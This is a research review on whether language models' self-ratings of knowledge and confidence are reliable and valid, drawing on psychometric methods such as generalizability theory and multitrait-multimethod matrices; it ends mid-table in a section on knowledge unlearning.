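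Researchers could test whether the anchors supply the order by swapping the experts' scores among the reference documents and checking whether the model's rankings follow the false scores. They could also have a second model, trained on different data, place the same documents against the same anchors. If both models produced the same ranking but could answer questions about different topics, the ranking would reflect the experts' view rather than either model's knowledge. The ordinary rankings don't have this problem because they used no expert scores. Their advantage over direct scores is therefore the more interesting result, even though the correlations are lower.

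### Repetition and bias

Averaging many ratings cancels random errors but leaves any error they all share. If a model's ratings of an answer are on average *b* points away from the true chance of success, the expected squared error of an average of *k* independent ratings is

*b*² + repeat variance ÷ *k*

The question with a 20 percent chance of success had an average rating of 71, so *b* is 51. With the original repeat variance of 55, a single rating is typically wrong by 51.5 points, and the average of 100 ratings by 51.0.

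Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found the same thing on a large scale in models that grade essays. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their average scores spanned 219 points, from 30 above the human reference to 189 below it. Yet their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 had correlations of 0.51 and 0.53, but the newer version scored the same essays 133 points lower.

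The study divided the variance in scores as follows.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences between essay topics | 3.5% |
| How severe each model is overall | 16.7% |
| Models' disagreements about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Models' disagreements about particular topics | 1.0% |
| Repeated scoring by the same model | 7.8% |

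Even unlimited repetition would remove only the last 7.8 percent. Another 32 percent depends on which model does the scoring, and repeating the same model's scores does not reduce it. Nine of the twelve models reached a dependability of 0.80, a common standard, with a single score, and the other three needed two. The models did much worse on accuracy. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best model's error was larger than the typical difference between two trained human graders. Sunkavalli concludes that repetition makes a biased estimate more precise but does not correct the bias.

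Setting the temperature to zero made the models' scores steadier but did little to make them more accurate. Temperature accounted for between 38 and 100 percent of each model's repeat variance, but setting it to zero changed no model's average severity by more than 9 points. Adjusting each model's scores with 100 human-scored essays helped more, reducing the typical error from 191 points to 160, although the models still disagreed about individual essays.

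Essay scores aren't self-ratings, and the Brazilian human scores came from practice websites with no information about the graders. But the 219-point spread between models doesn't depend on those human scores. Like a severe grader, a model that always rates its own knowledge too high can be consistent and still inaccurate.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists use generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to work out which kind of repetition is worthwhile. The theory treats every condition that could reasonably have been different as a possible source of error. For a model's ratings, these conditions include the wording of the prompt, the choice of model and the particular run. A researcher estimates the variance from each and then calculates how reliable the ratings would be with more wordings, models or runs.

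*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated data. Three models rate 120 short texts by learners of English, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination. Agreement between runs of the same model with the same wording ranges from 0.91 to 0.94, with a median of 0.93. Most studies would stop there and call the ratings highly reliable.

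To find out whether another researcher with an equally good prompt and model would get the same order, Kishore uses the variances that affect it. They are 1.089 for real differences between the texts, 0.052 for changes in their order from one wording to another, 0.154 for changes from one model to another, 0.072 for changes specific to a combination of wording and model, and 0.108 for variation between runs. With one wording, one model and one run,

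reliability = 1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

The 0.93 figure comes from counting the three middle terms as real differences. These terms stay the same from run to run, so repeated runs can't show that they are errors.

Using five runs divides only the last term by five, which raises reliability from 0.74 to 0.78. Even an unlimited number of runs would raise it only to 0.80. Using two wordings with each of two models takes only four ratings per text and gives a reliability of 0.88. Kishore chose the variances for the simulation, so these numbers don't estimate how any real model behaves, but the same arithmetic applies to real data.

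To adapt this method to one model's self-ratings, a study should keep the model fixed and vary the wording, the conversation and the starting number. Disagreements between models rating the same essay are errors because the essay has one quality to measure, but models rating their *own* knowledge should disagree wherever they know different things. Averaging their self-ratings would remove the differences that a test of self-knowledge looks for and leave mostly the difficulty common to all the models. If the simulated variances came from a study with the model fixed, reliability with one wording would be 0.84, still well below the 0.93 estimated from repeated runs.

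Kishore also built a bias into the simulation, so that the models gave longer texts higher scores than human raters did. The averaged ratings still had a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. None of the usual checks revealed the bias, and their measure of real differences between texts included some of the effect of length. The bias appeared only in a test of whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. A similar test for self-ratings could look at how familiar the names in a question are, or how technical the question sounds.

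### Stable self-descriptions that predicted little

Two studies of broader self-descriptions show how far stability and validity can diverge in real models. The larger, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), used 300 new questionnaire items about habits that language models actually have, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. This avoided the objection that models do badly on personality tests because the tests were written for people. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation, so anchoring on earlier replies can't explain the consistency of its answers.

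The answers formed five scales, with internal consistency of at least 0.930 and correlations between runs of at least 0.965. The models also differed from one another, so they were not all converging on the same answers. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five qualities. The average correlation between a model's self-description and the human ratings was 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

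Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain this. Unreliability limited the possible correlation to between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the scale. Human raters agreed most about how guarded the models were, but their ratings correlated at −0.14 with the models' own reports. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it far more guarded than average.

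Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, although with 25 models even this could be chance. Models that described themselves as wordy didn't write noticeably longer replies (a correlation of 0.12 with word count). Repeating the questionnaire gave an excellent measurement of how these models describe themselves, but those descriptions were only weakly related to how they behaved.

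In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to self-ratings of ability. They gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, a questionnaire about confidence in handling difficulties. Respondents rate ten statements, such as "I can usually find several solutions", from 1 to 4. The models filled it in without doing any task, and also after answering three maths questions, answering three questions about social situations, or writing three summaries.

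Across three repetitions, 95 percent of the item scores were identical. Changing the order of the statements left the total unchanged in 39 of 40 cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a total of 18 in all four conditions, and Grok 4 scored 31. The tasks didn't affect either model's professed confidence.

The tasks Jackson and colleagues used could barely test their conclusion that the scores didn't reliably reflect ability. Every model got every maths and social question right, so accuracy on those questions didn't vary. Only the summaries varied in quality, and there were just three of them. The perfect results do show that differences between models' scores on the maths and social questions had nothing to do with success on them. After the maths questions, total scores ranged from 18 to 31, although all the models had done equally well.

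The consistency also depended on repeating the questionnaire in the same way. When the researchers asked follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?", Gemma 3 27B's total after the summaries fell from 21 to 10, the lowest possible score, although its summaries had not changed.

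## Whether different ways of asking give the same answer

Repeated runs of one prompt can't show how much of a rating comes from the prompt itself, so researchers also need to ask in other ways. If a model relies on a single estimate of what it knows, the questions it gives high percentages should mostly be the same ones it bets more on and chooses to answer. The formats will agree much less if the model has a different default reply for each one.

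### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two formats can agree without measuring knowledge. A model's stated percentages and its bets might correlate because both reflect what it knows, or because both reflect a general tendency to sound sure. To separate explanations like these, Campbell and Fiske asked researchers to measure at least two traits, or qualities, using at least two methods for each. Their multitrait-multimethod matrix lists the correlation between every pair of the resulting measures.

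Suppose 40 models answer many questions about history and chemistry. For each subject, researchers record each model's average percentage rating, average bet and average sampling agreement. The table gives invented correlations between these measures across the 40 models. Numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and bold numbers are correlations between two methods of measuring knowledge of the same subject.

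| | History: percentage | Chemistry: percentage | History: bet | Chemistry: bet | History: agreement | Chemistry: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History: percentage | (0.89) | | | | | |
| Chemistry: percentage | 0.74 | (0.89) | | | | |
| History: bet | **0.30** | 0.12 | (0.85) | | | |
| Chemistry: bet | 0.12 | **0.30** | 0.63 | (0.85) | | |
| History: agreement | **0.40** | 0.16 | **0.48** | 0.19 | (0.80) | |
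| Chemistry: agreement | 0.16 | **0.40** | 0.19 | **0.48** | 0.42 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske gave four rules for reading such a table:

1. The bold correlations should be clearly above zero and reasonably large.
2. Each should be higher than the correlations in its row and column that share neither a subject nor a method.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different subjects under the same method.
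4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use.

The first rule concerns convergent evidence, and the others concern discriminant evidence. The fourth rule can be applied only with at least three traits, because two traits have only one relationship between them, which leaves no pattern to compare.

The invented ratings satisfy the first two rules but mostly break the third. A model's percentage for history has a correlation of 0.30 with its bets on history, but 0.74 with its percentage for chemistry. This is the pattern that reveals method variance. The drop from 0.74 to 0.12 when bets on chemistry replace percentages for chemistry gives an idea of its size. (The table assumes that 64 percent of the variance in percentages comes from each model's habitual level of confidence and only 25 percent from its knowledge of the subject.)

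If only percentages had been collected, the 0.89 and the 0.74 could be mistaken for evidence that models with more knowledge of history also have more knowledge of chemistry. In a real case that Campbell and Fiske describe, interviews gave a correlation of 0.64 between people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses, which looked like evidence of a general attitude to authority. When a checklist replaced the interview for one of the two attitudes, the correlation was only 0.08 or 0.19, depending on which attitude the checklist measured. The interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss had a correlation of −0.10.

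Researchers could also build a matrix for a single model. The cases might be 100 countries, and the traits might be the model's knowledge of each country's history and of its geography. If the model's ratings depended only on how famous each country is, the correlations between history and geography would be as high as the bold ones, which would break the second rule. That wouldn't prove the ratings wrong, since a model may well know more of everything about famous countries. Comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's is a better test of that.

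### Matrices for language models

Most work so far has used psychologists' questionnaires. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two personality tests. They required scores for the same trait on the two tests to correlate more strongly than scores for different traits, by an average of at least 0.40. But in both tests the model rates statements on a scale, so a habit of agreeing could affect both sets of scores. Each model's correlations also came from 1,250 versions of the prompt, many with different short biographies, so they partly measure how consistently the model plays a character.

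In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) measured how far 41 models claim distress and flaws, and how far they claim warmth and a sense of meaning, using three sets of items that shared no text. Correlations between sets averaged 0.84 for the same trait and 0.27 for different traits. A shared habit of agreeing would raise both figures, so the gap between them is good evidence that the two self-descriptions are distinct, though it doesn't show that either is true.

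Contreras also reports a matrix of correlations between the five scales made for language models and the five traits of a standard personality test. The largest correlation was 0.53, and with only 25 models, no correlation was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The two questionnaires measure different traits, so no cells in this matrix correspond to the bold cells.

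Method effects can be strong in benchmarks of ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice or marking by another model, was about twice as strong a predictor that two benchmarks would rank the models alike as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The benchmarks didn't test every concept in every format, so this is not a full matrix either. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a full matrix for model capabilities in general.

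No one seems to have published a full multitrait-multimethod matrix for self-rated knowledge. Most existing work fills in only part of one, using several methods to measure a single trait. Campbell and Fiske warned that such partial matrices tend to hide how strong method variance is.

### Three formats in five small models

The most detailed piece of evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who tested five Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Four were trained to follow instructions, and the fifth was a base model, trained only to predict text. The questions came in six tiers of 500: trivia about popular subjects, trivia about obscure ones, hard factual questions, school maths, easier competition maths and harder competition maths. In total, the five models gave 15,000 ratings in each format.

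The three formats were a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. Before the study, the researchers decided to treat the formats as measures of the same thing only if their rank correlations were at least 0.60. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and decisions to answer, and 0.25 between labels and decisions to answer.

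The ceiling on the numbers may have weakened the correlation, since seven in eight of them were 90 or higher. Campbell and Fiske found that similar bunching weakened correlations with people's ratings of themselves. When 124 clinical psychologists rated their own traits, their ratings bunched towards the favourable end. For assertiveness, teammates' ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with staff ratings, but only 0.46 with the psychologists' own ratings.

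A rough calculation shows how much the ceiling could limit the correlation between the Qwen models' ratings and their decisions. The models passed on 26.8 percent of the questions they rated at least 90. If we count only whether each rating was at least 90, the correlation would have been about 0.5 even if the models had passed on all 1,879 other questions. Differences among ratings from 90 to 100 could raise it, but 0.60 was a demanding target for ratings this bunched.

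The ceiling can't fully explain these low correlations. Bunching pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't normally make it negative, and the confidence interval for the −0.07 runs from −0.11 to −0.03. Bunched numbers also can't affect the 0.25 correlation between labels and decisions, because neither format uses the 0-to-100 scale. Having only two options does limit that correlation, but less severely. If a model passed on 30 percent of the questions, its decisions could still have a correlation of up to 0.79 with finely graded ratings, and somewhat less with five labels.

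The passes also contradict the confidence ratings. Under the study's scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. A model would therefore never pass on a question it rated at 90 if that rating reflected its actual confidence and it applied the scoring correctly.

Part of the disagreement may come from combining the models. The base model gave a fifth of the ratings, and in the label format it used almost only the two extreme labels. If a model that gives higher numbers than the others also passes more often, it lowers the combined correlation even if its own numbers and decisions agree. The paper doesn't report these three correlations separately for each model and task, so they may understate how consistent any one model's answers are across the different ways of asking.

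Campbell and Fiske listed three possibilities to consider when two methods disagree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing and each method elicits a different tendency. Small models that can't follow a scoring rule would fit either of the first two. If the third holds, "how well the model knows this" is not a single quantity that the different formats could all measure.

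### Larger models

The formats agree better in larger models, but unevenly. Kumaran compared label and number ratings with each model's later decision to give its answer or say "I don't know", using four models and two sets of questions. After accounting for whether the answer was right, the decision explained 11 to 48 percent of the variance in labels, roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.33 to 0.69. It explained 4 to 43 percent of the variance in numbers, or a correlation of about 0.20 to 0.66.

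The number range excludes Gemma 4 31B on one set of questions, where more than 98 percent of its numbers were 100. Its labels for the same answers were still related to its decisions, so a model whose ratings reach the ceiling on one scale may still give informative ratings on another. Dai and Wang's results with a 0-to-20 scale also support this.

The best format varied by model. Labels contributed most to predicting the decisions of the two Gemma models, while numbers contributed most for GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. A researcher who tested all four models with a single format would partly be comparing how well the format suited each one.

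### Murphy's decomposition

Agreement between formats doesn't show which format is most useful. To judge that, Ghosh and colleagues used a method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, which splits the Brier score into three parts. Sort the answers into groups with the same rating. Then

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

calibration term = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × (rating − share right in group)²

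resolution = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × (share right in group − overall share right)²

uncertainty = overall share right × (1 − overall share right)

Resolution measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right, so the ratings don't affect it.

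The constant rating of 70 has a calibration term of zero and a resolution of zero, so its Brier score of 0.21 comes entirely from the uncertainty term. The model that rates 60 answers at 90 and the other 40 answers at 40 also has a calibration term of zero, but its resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, which lowers its score to 0.15.

Ghosh and colleagues could compare three signals on the same 842 questions, which came from 10 of their 30 combinations of model and task. In this comparison, stated confidence is one of five labels rather than a number.

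| Signal | Calibration error, 15 bins | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The models got 28 percent of these questions right, so the uncertainty is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. The labels removed about 16 percent of it and sampling agreement about 31 percent. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score. The researchers had predicted that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst, but the data didn't support this.

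We can infer little about the models from the labels' good calibration, because the researchers recalibrated every signal before measuring the error. For each combination of model and task, they used a separate set of questions to convert the raw signal into a probability of being right. If answers labeled "certain" are right 35 percent of the time, this step turns "certain" into 35 percent. The raw numbers averaged at least 78 out of 100, but only 28 percent of answers were right, so without this step their calibration error would have been at least 0.50.

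Recalibration also makes the resolution figures hard to interpret. Suppose a model gives every question the same label on two tasks, an easy one where it gets 50 percent right and a hard one where it gets 10 percent right. After recalibration, the label means 50 percent on the easy task and 10 percent on the hard one. If the tasks are equally large, their combined resolution is 0.04, higher than the 0.032 in the table, even though the label did not distinguish between questions within either task.

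Differences between tasks add about as much to the figure for sampling agreement as to the figure for the labels, since both cover the same questions. The gap between 0.064 and 0.032 must therefore come mostly from how well each sorts questions within tasks. If so, the labels were less than half as good as sampling agreement at sorting questions within tasks, which is the sorting that matters.

The same bunching produced another misleading result. When the researchers split recalibrated ratings at 50 percent, they found 86 answers with low stated confidence and high sampling agreement, and only 9 with high stated confidence and low agreement. This imbalance does not establish that the models were too cautious. As the researchers point out, the second kind of answer could hardly occur, because in nearly every combination the recalibrated labels never rose above 50 percent.

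### From 0.09 to 0.83

Recalibration had its largest effect on the agreement between stated confidence and the probe. Across all combinations of model and task, the correlation between the two was 0.09 before recalibration and 0.83 after. Someone who saw only the second figure would think that the models' stated confidence closely matched their internal activity.

The increase mostly reflects differences in difficulty. Recalibration moves both signals towards the success rate of the particular model on the particular task. Both are then high where the model usually succeeds and low where it usually fails, and they rise and fall together across tasks even if they have nothing in common within any of them. In that case, and if both signals have the same spread, the combined correlation is

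r(combined) = variance between tasks ÷ (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

This reaches 0.83 when the variance between tasks is about five times the variance within them, even with no agreement about individual questions. The raw figure of 0.09 has the opposite problem, because differences in how models use the labels can hide agreement within each model. Researchers who want to know whether a model's words match its internal state need the correlation within each model and task.

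### The word-count baseline

Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether a model's ten sampled answers to a question would disagree more than usual, not whether the model was right. The probe is therefore not a fully independent check on sampling agreement, and some of the match between the two measures comes from this training.

The probe read the model's activations at the end of the question, before any answer. On factual questions, its AUROC passed 0.65 on average 7 percent of the way through the model's layers, compared with 28 percent for maths. The early result on factual questions may reflect how the questions were worded rather than whether the model can recall the answer. In 9 of the 11 factual cases, the probe at that layer did no better than a simple classifier trained on weighted word counts from the question alone, with no access to the model's activations.

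A likely reason is that certain words indicate what kind of fact a question asks for, and some kinds are harder than others. On obscure trivia, the word counts predicted the 7-billion-parameter instruction model's disagreement with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the early probe. On school maths, the word counts were much less predictive. For the base model, they were at chance (0.50), while the probe reached 0.71.

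Probes at later layers did better. The best of the 21 layers tested beat the word counts in all 24 cases, although choosing the best of 21 makes the probe look better than it is. The models may therefore compute something about their own chances of answering correctly, but the early signal could reflect little more than the question's topic.

### Estimates and factoids

Confidence can also look informative on one kind of question and useless on another. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 24 questions with numerical answers, such as how many stations the New York subway has. The model's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.55 with being right, though with so few questions the true value could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.80. On 12 short factual questions, the model rated eleven answers at 100 and one at 95. Automatic marking counted four answers as wrong, all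 of them rated 100.

Oliveira presents this as a gap between two abilities, with scores of 88 and 41. But the first score is a rescaled correlation and the second is a Brier score with deductions for ratings that barely vary, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. Two of the four "errors" were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Lord Ismay" for Hastings Ismay. A third, that the Hawaiian alphabet has 12 letters, is true if one leaves out the sign for the glottal stop. With so few real mistakes, the factual questions can't show whether the model would have rated a wrong answer lower.

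The two sets also used different scales, 1 to 10 for the estimates and 0 to 100 for the facts, so the change in behavior could come from the questions or from the scale. Using both scales for both sets would separate the two explanations, and a multitrait-multimethod design requires this. The 0-to-100 scale doesn't force a model to give every answer the same rating. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of the same 12 facts had a standard deviation of 15 points, and they averaged 92 for right answers and 79 for wrong ones.

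*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) has the same difficulty. Three Gemma 3 models passed a corrected version of Cacioli's screen when judged by their decisions to keep answers and bet on them, but their 0-to-100 ratings on the general exam MMLU had AUROCs of only 0.50, 0.51 and 0.57. The *Atlas* concludes that the quality of a model's confidence is specific to both the format and the task, but its data can't show which matters more.

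A model's claims about what it can do may also differ from what it attempts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), Mistral-7B said in a questionnaire that it could not handle "modality mismatch" requests, which call for something other than text, but it responded to a moderately large share of such requests when given them.

### Same questions, different confidence

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, used the same questions but asked GPT-4o for its confidence in three ways. GPT-4o either rated each answer as it gave it, answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right, or read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer. For the third format, the researchers collected the answers separately.

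| Questions | Accuracy | Rating each answer | Estimate after ten answers | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factual questions | 74% | 77% | 78% | 75% |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 31–36% | 87% | 78% | 25% |

The format hardly affected GPT-4o's average confidence on the ordinary questions, but it changed that average by 62 points on the hard ones, while accuracy varied by only 5 points. A study that used only the ordinary questions would have found the model's confidence accurate in every format.

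Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging it, so they recommend asking before the model answers. That format did best on hard questions, but its reported calibration error of 6 points on SimpleQA can't be right, because the average confidence was 11 points below the accuracy and calibration error can't be smaller than that gap. The formats also differ in more than timing, since one concerns a single answer and the others a batch of ten.

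The researchers then told three models from 2024 to adopt a persona. All three estimated that they would get more questions right when playing an expert in the subject than when playing a layman, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet also gave lower estimates when playing a woman than when playing a man, again with little change in accuracy, while GPT-4o's estimates hardly differed.

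The persona changed the model's ratings but not its knowledge, which makes it a clear source of method variance. A model told to play a layman might reasonably report the layman's confidence instead of its own, but then it should also have answered like a layman, and it didn't. Developers often begin a prompt by telling a model that it is an expert, and this evidence suggests that doing so can raise its ratings without making its answers more likely to be right. However, these models are old, and newer ones may be less affected.

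### Sampling agreement as a yardstick

Many studies use sampling agreement as the standard for judging self-ratings. Defenders of self-ratings can object that asking the same model the same question ten times measures reliability, in Campbell and Fiske's sense, and not validity. A model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer every time. A low self-rating would then be accurate even though sampling agreement is high.

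Combining a model's stated ratings with the agreement among its repeated answers can make calibration worse. Xu and colleagues drew three answers to each question and merged the two measures. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o got 29 percent right, and the combined measure had a calibration error of 57 points, compared with 49 for the stated ratings alone. The study used a temperature of zero, and if that also applied to these three answers, their agreement would have been uninformative.

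Sampling agreement is still useful despite this objection. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the labels or the probe did, though it took about ten times as much computation as a single answer. But the evidence for its value comes from checking it against an answer key, and that check has to be repeated for each new model and subject. Rewording the question between attempts, as Bao and colleagues did, makes the attempts less alike and moves the measure some way from reliability towards validity.

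The right standard for judging a rating also depends on what the rating is supposed to report. Oliveira distinguishes a strict sense of self-monitoring, in which stated confidence should match the model's internal confidence, from a looser one, in which it should match the facts. Agreement across repeated samples is a reasonable standard for the first sense but a risky one for the second. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times and rates it at 95 has described its own tendencies accurately, but the rating will still mislead a user who relies on it.

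## Whether the rating changes when the knowledge changes

Most of the evidence so far is correlational, so it can't show that a model's knowledge produces its ratings. Training text contains more about famous subjects, so a model learns more facts about them and also sees their names more often. If the model rated its knowledge by how familiar the names in a question were, its ratings would correlate with its knowledge without depending on it.

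### The causal account of validity

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a definition that excludes this case. Under it, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They argued that theories of validity should focus on what exists and what causes the scores, instead of on correlation and meaning as other theories do.

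On an older view, scores need only predict something useful to be valid. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, psychologists around 1900 treated validity as a single statistic, usually the correlation between test scores and some criterion. Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests, still defends a version of this view. It argues that because traits may not exist, nobody can check whether a test measures one, so a measure of sales performance is valid if it predicts sales performance.

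The predictive view is enough for a user who only wants to know which answers to check, as long as familiarity and knowledge are correlated. That correlation can weaken when a developer removes facts from a model or updates them. A rating based on familiarity would then stay high for a famous person whose details the model had lost. The objection about traits is also weaker here, because researchers can test whether a model can produce a particular fact. They can also change whether the model knows that fact and compare it with an unchanged copy, which psychologists can't do with people.

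### Adding and removing particular facts

The ideal experiment would start with a large set of invented facts, split at random into those the researchers teach the model and those they don't. The questions would have the same wording and cover the same topics in both sets. The model would answer and rate each question in a fresh conversation before and after the training. Then

effect of knowledge = change in ratings of taught facts − change in ratings of untaught facts

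Training can raise a model's confidence in general, even about facts it wasn't taught. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that as models learn about the people in their training data, they also become overconfident about people they have never encountered. The effect of knowledge is therefore the rise in ratings for taught facts minus the rise for untaught ones. If the average rating rises from 20 to 75 for taught facts and from 20 to 60 for untaught ones, knowledge accounts for 15 of the 55 points gained on taught facts.

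*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) studied false answers rather than self-ratings, but its method could be adapted to test self-ratings. The researchers taught a model one part of a synthetic set of facts and kept another part unknown. A test of self-ratings would need one more group, in which the model learns something else about an invented person, such as their job, and is then asked about their birthplace, so that it knows the name but not the answer.

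The researchers check for side effects using real facts they leave unedited. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), changing some facts in a model altered how it weighed documents against its memory on unedited facts. The researchers therefore compared the edited models with unedited ones and with models that had similar damage. After 1,000 edits by one method, Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance on the general exam MMLU. Such a model's ratings might fall for reasons unrelated to the edited facts.

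### Teaching a model invented facts

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, seem to have come closest to this design. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events. The model answered questions and, in separate conversations, said yes or no when asked whether it knew the answer. Afterwards, they trained it to judge its own knowledge, using only ordinary trivia questions.

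They measured how well the replies sorted right answers from wrong ones with

d′ = z(share of right answers with a "yes") − z(share of wrong answers with a "yes")

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means no sorting, and about 1 is moderate. In the table, a match means a "yes" with a right answer or a "no" with a wrong one.

| Stage | Right answers | d′ | Matches |
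|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the invented facts | 1.45% | 0.23 | 76.18% |
| After learning them | 51.64% | 0.20 | 53.92% |
| After self-knowledge training on trivia | 51.09% | 0.65 | 48.97% |

The first d′ means little, because the model got almost nothing right, and Park and colleagues attribute its few successes to accidental matches with generic words. The second is more informative. Judging from the published figures, the model claimed to know about 23 percent of the answers before learning and at least 46 percent afterwards. But it made this claim only about 6 to 8 percentage points more often for questions it got right than for those it got wrong. Familiarity with the invented stories, or a general shift towards saying yes, could explain why claims of knowledge rose even for answers the model got wrong.

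Park and colleagues take the final d′ of 0.65 as evidence that their training connected the model's self-reports to its newly acquired knowledge. The last column casts doubt on this. A model that got 51.09 percent right and answered "no" to every question would have 48.91 percent matches, and this one had 48.97. With a d′ of 0.65, that is possible only if the model answered "yes" to at most about one question in a thousand. Unless one of the figures is wrong, the model almost always answered "no", and the apparent improvement depends on very few replies. The same kind of training worked much better on trivia, raising d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 while the model answered "yes" to 38 percent of the questions.

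Even if a rating does rise after teaching, it may reflect how settled the model's answer is and not whether the answer is true. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. They compared these predictions with the models' accuracy and with their consistency, defined as

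consistency = 1 − entropy of the answer probabilities ÷ log(number of options)

Entropy is lowest when all the probability is on one option. A model that puts 97 percent of the probability on one wrong option out of four and 1 percent on each of the others has a consistency of 0.88 but an accuracy of 0.01.

On medical topics left out of its training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its actual accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below the 25 percent expected from guessing, although on many questions it chose the same wrong option almost every time. On arithmetic, where the test problems resembled the training problems, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues read the predictions from an added output, as with P(IK), so the models did not state them.

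An experiment that teaches a model facts should also teach it some false answers to questions about the real world. If the model's ratings rise as much for the false answers as for the true ones, they measure how firmly it holds an answer rather than whether the answer is correct.

### Editing and updating facts

Knowledge editing changes a chosen fact without retraining the whole model. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) edited false facts into ten models, for example that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. They then compared the probability the models assigned to the new answer with how often the models gave it.

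Two of the three editing methods, ROME and IKE, worked consistently. ROME alters a small part of the model's weights, and IKE puts the new fact in the prompt. On reworded questions, the models' confidence tended to rise less than their accuracy in giving the new answer. The researchers suggest that an edit succeeds as soon as the new answer is more probable than any other answer, so nothing raises its probability further to match the success rate.

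Confidence responded to the change, but too weakly. The study measured confidence as a token probability and didn't collect stated ratings. Models trained on human feedback were usually more overconfident to begin with, and this partly cancelled out the weak response, which can make a model look better calibrated after an edit.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) followed 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, through the training of eight open models. They tested whether each model could produce a fact and whether it could judge whether a statement of it was true. The models learned to recognize facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly.

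The researchers then taught the models new answers to the same questions. The models switched to giving the new answers but accepted both the old and the new ones as correct. The training included no statement that the old answers were now false.

Rating a finished answer requires a judgement similar to these true-or-false judgements, though they aren't self-ratings. After an update, a model might still rate an outdated answer highly if a user showed it one. The results also suggest that different self-ratings could respond to the same training at different times. A model might correctly rate a proposed answer as true when it still can't answer the question unaided, so researchers need to specify whether a rating is about recognizing a fact or producing it.

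### Removing knowledge

If knowledge causes self-ratings, a model that loses a set of facts should start answering that it doesn't know them. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with unlearning methods, which try to remove chosen knowledge and leave the rest intact. The researchers removed knowledge of hazardous biology from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then asked the models about it. The table shows how often each model declined to answer or said it was unsure, and how often it did so again when asked the same question.

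| Version | Declined or unsure | Also when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% |
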